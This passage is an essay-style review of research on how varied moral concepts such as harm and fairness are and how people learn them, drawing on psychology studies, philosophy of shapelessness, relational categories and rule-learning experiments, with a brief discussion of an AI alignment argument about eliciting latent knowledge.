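The argument continued on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One contributor asked whether a theory that reduces so many moral concepts to harm was too good to be true. On the other side, *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* defended the claim that studies had disconfirmed Moral Foundations theory using the theory's own scenarios and definitions.

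For measuring variety, the main difference between the two theories is how they define harm. Researchers who work with moral foundations have usually taken harm to mean physical or emotional suffering. In one of their sets of test cases, someone deliberately hurts a victim in all 27 harm scenarios. In one scenario, a woman throws her cat across the room. This definition makes harm a fairly uniform category and leaves other kinds of wrong outside it.

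Schein and Gray also count damage to souls, families and nations as harm. In their example, Brahmans in India consider it highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral, because they believe it condemns the father's soul to eternal suffering. A learner comparing visible features would find this meal very unlike a stabbing. So the dyadic view makes harm more varied on the surface, even if every case fits the same underlying template.

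### How many contexts does one act need?

People can judge the same act very differently in different circumstances. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, studied six acts that break a common moral rule, such as stealing and lying for one's own benefit. They prepared 300 short scenarios, 50 for each act, partly with the help of a language model. They then asked 101 people, most of them French or Spanish, to judge 50 scenarios each by choosing "blame", "support" or "neutral". In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 per cent of those who judged this scenario supported the farmer and 18 per cent blamed him.

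A computer program then sorted the scenarios for each act into "moral contexts", which are groups that drew similar proportions of the three answers. For comparison, the researchers also used K-means, a standard method of finding clusters:

| Act | Contexts, researchers' program | Contexts, K-means |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4 | 2 |
| Killing to protect | 5 | 4 |
| Lying for one's own benefit | 5 | 3 |
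| Lying to support someone | 6 | 3 |
| Stealing | 6 | 2 |
| Illegal protest | 6 | 2 |

The six acts have 32 contexts in total by one method and 16 by the other. The researchers prefer their own program because it gave more stable results and separated scenarios that K-means grouped together, such as one that 40 per cent of people thought immoral and one that 80 per cent did.

The higher count may be partly due to chance, though. The researchers tuned their program on simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgements each, but only about 17 people judged each real one. If exactly half of all people would blame the person in a scenario, the share who do so in a random group of 17 could easily be anywhere from 29 to 71 per cent. The program starts a new context when a scenario's answers differ from every existing context by more than 0.12 on a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For n judges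 and three possible answers, the probability that a scenario crosses this threshold by chance is roughly e^(−0.12n), which is practically zero for 1,000 judges but about 13 per cent for 17. A later step merges similar contexts, which may remove some of the false ones.

These contexts group scenes by how people judged them, not by how similar the scenes look, so they aren't distinct kinds of act. For example, a father who steals food for his starving children and a soldier who takes enemy rations for his platoon fall into the same context. When the researchers grouped the original scenarios by their wording, they found 12 clusters across all six acts, or about two per act. They drew the scenarios from dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity, so people's judgements of more ordinary thefts and lies probably vary less.

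Acts with the same number of contexts can differ greatly in how predictable people's judgements are. Killing to protect and lying for one's own benefit both had five contexts. The researchers used language models to list circumstances that might matter, such as an armed attacker, and predicted the majority's judgement from those lists. Depending on the model and its instructions, the predictions were right for 82 to 94 per cent of the killings but 22 to 38 per cent of the lies. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Perhaps the circumstances that excuse a killing are easier to name than those that excuse a lie, or the models listed the wrong ones for lies.

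### What do crimes and just decisions have in common?

Another way to measure variety is to count the features that all members of a category share. *An investigation of the nature of abstract concepts* (Hampton, 1981) did this for eight concepts, two of them close to harm and fairness. In the study, 32 students listed what mattered in deciding whether something was, for example, a crime or a just decision. Other people supplied examples and sorted them into typical members, unusual members and non-members. Four students per concept then judged which features applied to which examples.

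The table shows how many of the listed features applied to all eight members of each category:

| Concept | Features common to all eight members |
|---|---|
| A science | 12 of 15 |
| A crime | 11 of 15 |
| A kind of work | 7 of 15 |
| A rule | 5 of 12 |
| A work of art | 4 of 15 |
| An instinct | 3 of 12 |
| A belief | 3 of 15 |
| A just decision | 2 of 16 |

By this measure, "crime" is one of the most uniform concepts on the list and "just decision" is the least uniform. This is evidence against treating moral concepts as one group that is more varied than the rest.

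The eight crimes were murder, rape, mugging, robbery, treason, antisemitism, neglecting animals, and drinking and driving. They look very different, but the students judged that all of them broke a rule, had a victim and hurt someone. The just decisions included freeing an innocent person, giving women the vote, awarding an obvious penalty in football and declaring war in 1939. The eight just decisions had only two features in common, that somebody made the decision and that it rested on moral principles.

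Crime may be a more uniform category than harm, because the law helps to define it. Breaking a statute was one of the 11 shared features, but a cruel joke or a broken promise usually doesn't break one. The number of shared features also depends on how general they are, since "an act or deed" fits almost anything a person does.

Sharing many features doesn't give a category a clear boundary either. Hampton added up the students' ratings to measure how well each example fitted the whole list of features. Adultery scored 46, higher than neglecting animals at 43, even though the judges had classed adultery as a non-crime and neglecting animals as a crime.

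Hampton had used a similar method on concrete categories, such as fruit, and found that most of them couldn't be defined by features common to all members. Sweetness matters to whether something is a fruit, for example, but lemons aren't sweet. So just decisions are like everyday categories in having few features in common.

*A New Investigation of the Nature of Abstract Categories* (Stukken, Verheyen and colleagues, 2009) later found a similar contrast between crimes and virtues. Students rated 15 crimes and 15 virtues on how good an example of the category each was. Crimes with more of the category's features got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.72. For virtues, the correlation was only 0.04, though it rose to 0.49 when the researchers also considered features that the virtues shared with other categories. Fifteen examples give only a rough estimate, but virtues, unlike birds and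 crimes, may not have a common centre that examples can be near or far from.

### Equal, earned or needed

People judge fairness by different standards, which may be one reason fair decisions have so little in common. Suppose Ana and Bea earn £90 selling cakes. Ana baked two-thirds of them, and Bea is behind with her rent. Someone who cares about equality would give them £45 each, and someone who cares about merit would give Ana £60 and Bea £30. Someone who cares about need might give Ana £20 and Bea £70. A machine that averaged these three answers would give Ana about £42 and Bea £48, a split that none of the three chose.

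Hampton's students didn't agree on a standard either. When describing a just decision, all 32 said that somebody has to make it, but no more than 11 mentioned any other feature. Eleven mentioned majority support, eight impartiality, five giving people what they deserve and four the general benefit. They agreed much more about crime, where 24 mentioned an adverse effect on a victim and 23 mentioned breaking a law or rule.

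The same person might want votes shared equally, prizes given on merit and hospital beds given to whoever needs them most. In that case, fairness has at least three subtypes. But if three people would divide the same money differently, they disagree about what is fair. To tell subtypes from disagreement in labels collected across many people and settings, researchers need to record who gave each label and ask each person about several settings.

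### Boundaries that move

The variety within a concept can also change over time, as in the "concept creep" that Haslam described. *Moralization and Harmification* explains the broadening of the concept of harm as a feedback loop. When people come to see something such as smoking as harmful, they also start to see it as immoral, which makes it look even more harmful. The loop could add both new subtypes and milder cases to the concept.

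Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people also expand a concept when clear examples of it become less common over a series of judgments. People began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. They also began to reject innocuous research proposals as unethical once unethical ones became rare. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it, and even when they instructed and paid people to resist it.

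This could happen if people compare each case with others they have seen recently. For example, a reviewer might reject any proposal that seems clearly worse than average. If half the proposals score 80 out of 100 for how worrying they are and the rest score about 20, the average is about 50 and a proposal that scores 40 passes. If only one in ten scores 80, the average falls to about 26 and the reviewer rejects the same proposal.

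Levari's team found the effect with dots, faces and ethical judgements, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one task. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the paper among those it would like to see replicated with new data. The experiments are evidence mainly that concepts can grow to include milder cases. Purple is next to blue on a scale of colour, so people counting purple dots as blue doesn't explain how a concept such as bullying spread from the schoolyard to the office.

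The rarity effect should widen a concept of harm only while clear cases are becoming less common, whereas the feedback loop could widen it even while they are becoming more common. Either would make it harder to compare measurements from different times. Two groups of raters with the same concept might label the same borderline joke differently if one group had just read about assaults and the other about minor rudeness. People who label data for AI companies could shift in the same way if they see fewer clearly harmful answers as the systems improve.

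### How much do people disagree?

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people disagree about which values social media posts express. In the study, 1,079 Americans each read 30 posts from X, drawn from a set of 5,211. They rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed 19 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and humility. Raters agreed that one post, which pointed out that not all disabilities are visible, expressed concern for everyone's welfare and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

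The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.20, where 1 means they ranked the values in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everybody else's was 0.26. These figures are low, especially since everyone had received training on what the values meant and had passed a short test.

The researchers describe this measure as very conservative. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any value, the measure leaves them out, although they agree completely.

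A simpler measure is how far a typical rater was from the average of the others. Across all values, the gap was 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. It was 1.6 for caring, which is probably the value closest to avoiding harm, and 0.4 for personal security. A small gap could mean that people share a clear concept, or that few posts involved the value and so nearly everyone gave most posts a zero.

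Some of the disagreement was systematic, not just carelessness or chance. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value themselves helped to predict whether they would see it in a post. The researchers also built a model that used each person's answers to 25 extra questions, and its predictions matched that person's ratings better than a single set of predictions for everyone did.

These results can't be compared directly with what Marti, Wu and colleagues found about penguins, because their figure is a probability, the 0.20 is a correlation, and the two studies asked people to do different things. The studies show that people differ over both values and animals, but not which they differ over more. Rating which values a post expresses is also different from judging whether an act is harmful, so people might agree more or less about harm.

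People can disagree about harm even if they have the same concept of it. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers. One keeps his birds in tiny cages with their beaks seared off and sees nothing wrong with it, while the other attributes a rich mental life to his turkeys and hates the idea of hurting them. Both might agree that making a feeling creature suffer is harmful, and disagree only about how much a turkey feels. Similarly, Gray and Pratt (2024) argue in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* that people everywhere construct harm from elements such as intention, causation and suffering, but that what they see as harmful depends on their culture.

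Different assumptions about who is vulnerable seem to explain part of the political disagreement over harm. In the twelve studies of *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differ in how vulnerable they consider four groups: the environment, "the othered", the powerful and the divine. People's assumptions about these groups predicted their moral judgements, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did. A learner who receives conflicting labels about turkeys may therefore learn more by asking what each person believes about turkeys than by collecting more labels.

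### The missing comparison

No study seems to measure how varied harms are on the same scale as birds or furniture. Hampton's table comes fairly close, but it compares crimes and just decisions only with other abstract concepts. Verheyen, Stukken and colleagues (2011), in *The generalized polymorphous concept account of graded structure in abstract categories*, asked people to rate crimes and virtues using the same instructions an earlier team had used for concrete categories. But people rated how good an example each item was, and two equally good examples can be very different from each other.

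A study to fill this gap would ask people how similar pairs of things are, for both moral and ordinary concepts. Researchers could choose six moral concepts, such as bullying and cheating, and six ordinary ones, such as birds and furniture. One group would list members of each category, and the researchers would pick 15 from each, including some that few people mentioned. A second group would rate the similarity of pairs from the same category and from different ones. The 180 members form 16,110 pairs. If each person rated 200 pairs and every pair got ten ratings, the study would need about 800 raters.

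The researchers could then divide the average distance between two members of a category by the average distance from those members to members of neighbouring categories. For birds, the neighbours might be fish and bats, and for bullying they might be rough play and strict teaching. The researchers could estimate the number of subtypes by looking for clusters within each category. To measure disagreement, they would ask people which cases belonged to each category and ask the same people again a few weeks later. Repeating the question would separate lasting differences between people from one person's inconsistent answers.

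The format of the items could bias the results. A robin can be presented as a single word or a picture, but describing a case of fraud takes a sentence, and longer descriptions give people more differences to notice. Describing every item in a sentence of about the same length would reduce this bias. People may also compare acts by their setting unless something draws their attention to the victim, so it would help to have some people rate how similar the acts are overall and others rate how similar their effects on people are.

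The study would also have to compare equally broad concepts. Harm includes bullying, fraud and assault, much as "animal" includes birds, fish and insects. If the study compared harm with birds, harm would probably be more varied simply because it is broader. A fairer test would compare harm with animals, and bullying with birds.

An easier first step would be to use data that Verheyen and colleagues already have. They asked five students which of 299 features applied to each of 105 examples, 15 from each of seven categories: crimes, virtues, diseases, emotions, sciences, media and art forms. Anyone with the full set of answers could calculate how much two crimes typically differ and compare that with how much two diseases or two art forms do, although the data include no birds or furniture.

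## Do harmful acts share a pattern that a learner could pick up?

A punch, a fraudulent loan, a humiliating rumour and a withheld medicine are all harmful, but they look nothing alike. A learner who knows these examples can recognize that blackmail is also harmful only if something connects it to them. People usually recognize new cases like this. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the connection is in the acts or only in how people react to them. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with ordinary categories such as bridges and traps.

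### Concepts without a shape

In his 1981 essay *Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following*, the philosopher John McDowell suggested that cruel acts might have nothing in common that one could describe without evaluating them. He was criticizing R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who on his reading held that the world itself contains no values. In their view, someone who calls an act cruel detects some ordinary feature of it and takes an attitude to that feature. If so, every evaluative word should have a value-free counterpart that picks out the same things, which McDowell doubted.

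Philosophers call this claim shapelessness. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that a concept's "shape" is whatever unites the things that fall under it. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's point that one can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of somebody sensitive or forgetting to ask a person to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain, but isn't being cruel. In an example from Simon Kirchin, which Väyrynen also quotes, refusing a child chocolate might be cruel, or kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, but sharing it might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. New details can keep reversing the judgement, so a list of the visible features of past kind acts may not settle the next case.

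Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Philosophers call this principle supervenience. McDowell accepted it but pointed out that it does little to guarantee a pattern. Suppose acts have only three yes-or-no features: whether they cause pain, whether the agent intends it and whether the other person has agreed. That makes eight kinds of act, and 2^8 = 256 ways to call some kinds cruel and the rest not. All 256 obey supervenience, because acts of the same kind always get the same label, but only six depend on a single feature.

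Nobody has proved that evaluative concepts are shapeless. Roberts notes that McDowell didn't claim to have proved it, and Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest claim Väyrynen found was that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that for all he knows they are not.

### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Part of their case is that people manage to learn moral words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

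1. People learn a moral word from a limited number of cases, since nobody can meet them all.
2. They can then apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people have latched onto.
4. So the acts that fall under a moral word share a pattern.

The pattern could be complicated. Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games could still share the property of having feature F1, F2 or F3. Tsu points out that this helps only if the list consists of features rather than the games themselves. Any collection of things can be described by listing its members, and a list like "tennis or chess or poker" wouldn't help anyone recognize a new game.

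Jackson, Pettit and Smith also describe how moral judgements change as people learn more facts. Someone learns that a person broke a promise and judges the act wrong, then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, then learns that it cost many more lives and judges it wrong again. A learner who recorded only the broken promise would see conflicting labels for the same act, but could predict all three judgements by also counting the lives saved and lost.

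The second step is open to doubt because raters disagree so much about values. But people agree about many clear cases they have never seen before, and that agreement needs an explanation.

Tsu lists four objections to the third step. Two of them are objections to the idea that people learn a feature shared by every case. People identify robins as birds faster than penguins, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like. They also know useful generalizations with exceptions, such as "birds fly". A learner can still pick up a pattern without finding anything that all cruel acts share, either by comparing a new act with typical cruelties or by learning a rule and its exceptions.

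The third objection is that nobody has stated such a pattern, even for "game", and that a pattern too complex to state would also be too complex to learn. But children follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and the image network in Sorscher's study could recognize coatis without anyone writing down a rule for them.

The fourth objection, which Tsu develops from McDowell, is more serious because the pattern may come from the people judging the acts. Tsu describes an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances for his even older parents. A Chinese observer would recognize the dance as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not see why anyone would call them pious. To understand that, the foreigner would have to learn how the locals see parents and children.

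### A pattern in the acts or in the judges?

The argument from learning does show that people's labels aren't arbitrary. Suppose acts differ in 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 1,048,576 kinds of act, and somebody labels each kind by tossing a coin. A learner who had seen the labels for 1,000 kinds would still have to guess all the others. People do much better than guessing when they learn which acts are cruel, so something must make those labels predictable.

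However, the labels might be predictable only to someone who reacts as the judges do. Two friends with the same sense of humour may laugh at the same new joke without knowing what funny jokes have in common. Similarly, a person may recognize cruelty partly by wincing at it. Cruel acts therefore share a pattern of a sort, because they tend to make people wince and something in the acts helps cause that reaction. A scientist could in principle describe this pattern without making any value judgments, but the description might have to cover how most of a human brain works.

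A learner without human reactions would need a shorter standard, one of limited length and complexity, which *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls "surveyable". People's ability to learn moral words doesn't show that a surveyable standard exists, because they may rely on reactions they already share. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gave a related reply in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted that people might learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that the instances must be similar in ways that only a believer in general principles could accept. He also suggested that neural networks could help explain how people learn this way. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions that suggestion, using simple networks that classify moral cases.

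Even if harm is shapeless, it may not be unusual. Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative words have the same problem. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in terms that don't already rely on the concept, and the same may be true of "painful". Yet children learn all three words. So the lack of a value-free definition can't by itself make "harm" harder to learn than "horse".

Whether things count as similar also depends on how one compares them. Tsu's example is jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They differ in structure and chemical composition, and some pieces look completely different while others look alike. Jade could reasonably be two categories for a chemist and one for a shopper.

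### Categories that depend on relations

Psychologists have studied relational categories, whose members can look different but play the same part in a situation. Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, contrast these with categories such as tulips and camels, whose members share many intrinsic features. A bridge connects two things, which may be river banks, generations or ideas. A robbery involves a thief, some goods and a victim, but a robbery at a bank needn't look like one in an alley. In an informal count, about half of the 100 most common English nouns were relational.

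The four harms from the start of the section fit the template of harm that Schein and Gray proposed. Each has an agent who does something that damages a victim:

| Agent and act | Damage | Victim | A harmless act that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker punches someone | A bruise | A stranger | A friendly slap on the back |
| A salesman arranges a fraudulent loan | Lost savings | A widow | A fair loan |
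| A pupil spreads a humiliating rumour | A ruined reputation | An absent classmate | Good news about an absent classmate |
| A nurse withholds a medicine | A worse illness | A patient who needs it | Withholding a medicine from a patient who is allergic to it |

Suppose a learner records only whether the agent touches the other person, whether money changes hands, whether the agent uses words and whether the other person is present. On these four features, the harmful acts are less similar to one another than to the four harmless acts. Two harmful acts differ in 2.2 features on average, while a harmful act and a harmless one differ in only 1.6, because each harmful act matches its harmless counterpart exactly.

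If the learner instead records whether the act leaves someone worse off, all four harmful acts match and all four harmless ones differ from them. The acts are the same as before, but harm has changed from a scattered category to a uniform one because the learner recorded a different feature. Real acts have many more features, so the contrast would be less stark.

This works only if the learner can tell when someone is worse off. A bruise and an empty bank account are easy to check. But if the classmate never hears the rumour and nobody treats him differently, deciding whether the rumour damaged him requires a view about what makes a life go badly. Judging damage may therefore involve the evaluation that McDowell thought people couldn't remove.

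A partial description can still help. Roberts discusses an analysis on which an act is tactful if it is good because of certain features, left unlisted, that have to do with concern for other people's feelings. Similarly, a learner might know that harm has to do with how someone's life goes, without knowing everything that makes it go worse. The learner would then at least know to pay attention to the widow's savings and not to the colour of the salesman's tie.

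### How people find the relation

Relations are harder to notice than objects. Gentner and Kurtz describe an experiment in which adults watched silent videos of mothers talking to young children. A beep sounded each time the mother said a particular word, which the adults had to guess. After six instances, they guessed 45 per cent of the nouns but only 15 per cent of the verbs, which usually name relations. The adults could see what was happening each time, but not which part of it the word referred to. In another study, with artificial categories, people learned relational categories very poorly from many examples, but learned them better than ordinary categories when told the rule.

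People also find it harder to think of examples of relational categories. In Gentner and Kurtz's study, participants who had four minutes to list members of a category listed an average of 23.2 for categories such as animals and fruit, but 14.2 for relational ones such as traps, weapons and filters. This may be because people are familiar with more animals than filters. But if members of a relational category are also less likely to remind people of each other, teachers who make up examples of harm could easily leave out whole subtypes.

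Seeing two examples together can help a learner pick up what they share. Gentner and Namy (1999) studied four-year-olds in *Comparison in the Development of Categories* and proposed that comparison helps children notice deeper relations between members of a category. In their later paper, *Making a Silk Purse Out of Two Sow's Ears* (Namy and Gentner, 2002), children who had compared two members chose other things of the same kind, while those who had seen only one relied more on appearance. For example, a child who has seen only an apple might pick a red ball as another one, while a child who has compared an apple and a pear might pick a banana. Kurtz, Boukrina and Gentner (2013) extended this work to new relational categories in *Comparison promotes learning and transfer of relational categories* by showing people training examples together.

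Comparison can fail if no relation is common to every member of a category. Kittur, Hummel and Holyoak (2004) give an example with four relations and four members, each of which lacks a different relation. A learner who compares the first two members and keeps only what they share is left with two relations. Comparing these with the third member leaves one, and comparing that with the fourth leaves none.

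Some harms may be like this. Consider four things that often go with harm: intent, suffering, lasting loss and lack of consent.

- A careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg without intending to.
- A rumour costs someone a promotion she never knew she might get, so she doesn't suffer.
- An insult hurts but causes no lasting loss.
- A lender openly offers terms designed to take a borrower's house, and the borrower agrees to them.

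Each case has three of the four features, but each lacks a different one, so a learner who kept only the features shared by every case would have none left.

Jung and Hummel (2015), in *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle*, describe an experiment with the same structure. Each picture showed a circle and a square, with one shape larger, one darker, one higher and one in front. The circle had three of these four relations to the square in category A and one in category B. Any two pictures in A differed in two relations, but so did three-quarters of the pairs with one picture from each category. Compared relation by relation, pictures in A were therefore hardly more similar to one another than to pictures in B.

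Some participants had to sort the pictures into A and B, while others had to say whether the circle or the square was "winning". The right answers were equivalent, but people who judged the winner learned much faster, and many more of them succeeded. They had a reason to add up the advantages. By that measure, every circle in A scored three and every circle in B scored one, so neither category varied. For harm, "Who ended up worse off?" might work the same way, since it applies to the cyclist, the lost promotion, the insult and the house.

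Jung and Hummel then tested another way to learn such categories, using drawings of imaginary bugs. In an experiment with 45 students, they divided each species into subspecies whose members all shared two relations. Learning the subspecies made it easier to learn the species, but only for students who saw two bugs from the same subspecies side by side. In a second experiment, students got no such benefit if they learned the species first or if they compared bugs without learning the names of the subspecies.

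If this applies to harm, a teacher should start with subtypes such as injury and fraud, compare examples within each, and only then group the subtypes under one word. But the students were learning to classify bugs by the sizes and shades of their parts, and nobody disputed the right answers.

### When people dispute the pattern itself

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art, democracy and social justice. He thought people could reasonably keep arguing about how to use these concepts even though no general principle could settle the argument. He compared them to a sport with no final score, in which each team has its own style of play and its supporters insist that it is the true champion. The rivals admire some of the same achievements but give different weight to the parts of those achievements.

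Fairness fits this description well. If Ana did most of the baking, someone who cares about merit will think giving her most of the cake money is like giving a medal to the fastest runner. Someone who cares about need may think it is more like giving a hospital bed to the healthiest patient. They compare the same decision with different things, so they place it in different parts of their similarity spaces.

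Each person's version of fairness might still be easy to learn, since "divide the money according to the work" and "give most to whoever needs it most" are both simple rules. A learner who received both people's examples without knowing who labelled which would find neither rule. A contested concept can therefore look patternless even when each person who uses it follows a simple pattern. Teachers can begin with cases that few people contest, such as equal pocket money for children of the same age who do the same chores, but these cases don't show which version of fairness to apply to Ana and Bea.

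Much disagreement about harm could instead come from people not knowing enough of the facts. The two turkey farmers might agree if they learned more about what turkeys feel. Gallie's kind of dispute would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. For example, two people might know everything about a rumour that its victim never hears, and still disagree about whether it harmed him.

New situations can also force people to decide what a concept means, even when the concept has little to do with morality. *Robert Miles's Shortform* (Miles, 2022) discusses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a proposal that aims to get AI systems to report truthfully what they know. It is partly meant to avoid having to teach machines values. Developers would train a system to answer only factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people would use the answers to judge the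 system's plans by their own values.

Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that factual questions aren't enough:

1. A system's plans could lead to situations so strange that people's present concepts don't fit them.
2. People would then revise or extend their concepts.
3. How they did so would depend on what they care about.
4. A dataset of purely factual questions leaves out what people care about.
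5. So a system could learn people's present concepts perfectly and still fail to predict how they would extend them.

The concept of death has changed in roughly this way. Ventilators let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals and the difficulty of obtaining organs for transplants. Someone who knew exactly how doctors had used the word "dead" in 1900, but nothing about these concerns, would have had trouble predicting the proposal.

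The third step may not hold for every concept, since people might extend some mainly to make better predictions. The fourth depends on which factual questions the dataset includes. "Would most people call this patient dead after thinking about it for a month?" is a question of fact, but the answer carries information about people's values. Miles's argument therefore works best against a dataset that leaves out such questions. In a reply to the post, Charlie Steiner compared the difficulty to that of defining what would have happened if some piece of mathematics had been different. The right definition there also depends on what people want to use it for.

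If Miles is right, a developer can't teach a machine what "harm" means before teaching it what people value. But his example was an ordinary object, a diamond on a pedestal, so his argument doesn't show that moral concepts are harder to extend than ordinary ones. The problem may arise sooner for moral concepts, because people already disagree about what matters in familiar cases.

### Varied in which features?

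The same things can form a uniform category for one learner and a varied one for another. Shang and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network to recognize 35 rules in the same kinds of picture rows, then looked at how the networks represented rows that followed five new rules. Training increased the distance between the centres of the new categories, relative to their spread, in all four networks, especially in one designed to reason about relations. In that network, rows that followed the same rule also came to vary along fewer dimensions, while in the other three they came to vary along more. On the puzzles that people also tried, the relational network was wrong 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for people, and it tended to make more errors on the same rules that people did.

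Learning can also transform the features a learner compares, so that things that didn't seem alike before come to seem alike, as Clatterbuck and Gentry describe in *Learning incommensurate concepts*. A child who starts to notice when someone feels left out may see a similarity between not inviting someone and shoving them.

So the second step of the argument that values are hard to learn, the claim that moral concepts are highly varied, is incomplete until someone says which features to compare. Harmful acts clearly vary a lot in how they look, as do weapons and bridges, but the acts may vary much less in who does what to whom. That would fit Hampton's finding that crimes share most of their features. He found that just decisions share far fewer, although someone who judged them all by a single standard, such as merit, might find them more alike.

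A learner that compares only how acts look will probably need examples of many subtypes of harm, and may still confuse a fraudulent loan with a fair one. A learner that can already tell when someone is worse off may need few examples of theft or assault, but more of cases where people disagree about what being worse off means, such as a rumour its target never hears. To predict how many examples a machine needs, researchers would have to measure how widely harmful acts are spread in the machine's own similarity space. Human similarity ratings could replace that measurement only if the machine's similarities matched people's.

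## How do people learn moral rules from so few examples?

Children seem to learn moral concepts from few labelled cases. They would need a great many if they learned the concepts from scratch and the concepts were as varied as they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* explains that a newcomer to a community has to notice which behaviour its norms govern and then work out what the rules are. Children do much of this without deliberate teaching. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely explained moral rules and mostly just said "no!" or "don't!". It also cites evidence that three-year-olds already have a subtle grasp of rules, and that young children can learn a rule from a single case.

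### From a few violations to a narrow rule

Suppose a teacher scolds a pupil for spilling paint on the classroom floor. The rule might be "don't spill paint", or it might be "keep paint off the floor", which a pupil would also break by watching a tin tip over and doing nothing. The scolding fits both rules, but most people would assume the first.

Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed a third explanation, the size principle. The narrow rule forbids only spilling, while the wide rule also forbids failing to prevent a spill. If those failures made up half of the wide rule's violations, each scolding for spilling would be twice as likely under the narrow rule. Four scoldings for spilling would favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1.

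The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people saw examples of rule violations and then judged new cases. After seeing examples in which someone caused an outcome, participants also counted other actions with other outcomes as violations. But they didn't count cases where someone merely failed to prevent an outcome, unless the examples had included such cases.

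So the participants ignored differences between the actions, as a learner of a relational category should, but paid attention to whether the person had caused the outcome. They could therefore generalize across varied actions without seeing an example of each one.

The size principle alone can't explain how quickly participants learned the narrow rule. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 study inferred it after a single violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. On the numbers above, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1.

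The evidence could be weaker still outside the laboratory, because adults may notice a spill more readily than a failure to prevent one. If only a tenth of scoldings under the wide rule were for failing to prevent a spill, each scolding for spilling would favour the narrow rule by just 1.11 to 1. Reaching 16 to 1 would take about 26 scoldings instead of four.

### What people already expect of a rule

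Ayars and Nichols suggest that people infer the narrow rule so fast because they have learned what rules are usually like. Most rules people meet forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen, so people expect the next rule to be the same. Psychologists call such an expectation about a whole class of categories an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will guess, after drawing one blue marble from a new bag, that the rest are blue.

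An overhypothesis, such as the expectation that rules are narrow, can replace several examples. A learner who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of narrow rules reaches 18 to 1 after one scolding for spilling paint. An undecided learner needs about four scoldings to become equally confident.

To find out whether people really form such expectations, Ayars and Nichols ran three studies:

- In the first, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing one. They then learned a new rule. Those who had learned the second kind were more likely to think that the new rule, too, forbade allowing the outcome.
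- In the second, some participants learned one rule that forbade allowing an outcome and others learned three. Those who had learned three were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way.
- The third used laws. Some participants saw laws that punished people even for accidents, and they were more likely than others to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that experience can change what people expect of rules, but not that experience created those expectations, since evidence could also change an innate bias.

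It is a little surprising that a few rules had any effect. Suppose a learner starts out thinking narrow and wide rules equally likely, then meets 100 narrow ones, which are rules against doing things. By the usual formula, the learner would give the next rule a 99 per cent chance of being narrow. Three wide rules would lower that estimate only to 96 per cent, and most experiments would miss so small a change. The participants may have treated the study's rules as a separate group, as a visitor might treat the rules of a foreign country. If so, people hold different expectations for different settings, and a teacher could change how pupils interpret one set of rules without changing their view of rules in general.

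People also have expectations about actions the rules don't mention. A museum that lists three forbidden activities seems to allow the rest, while one that lists three permitted activities seems to forbid the rest. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) reports that people make these inferences when they learn only prohibitions or only permissions. When they learned one of each, they still tended to assume that anything else was allowed, though less so for actions that might be harmful.

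### Whom does a rule cover?

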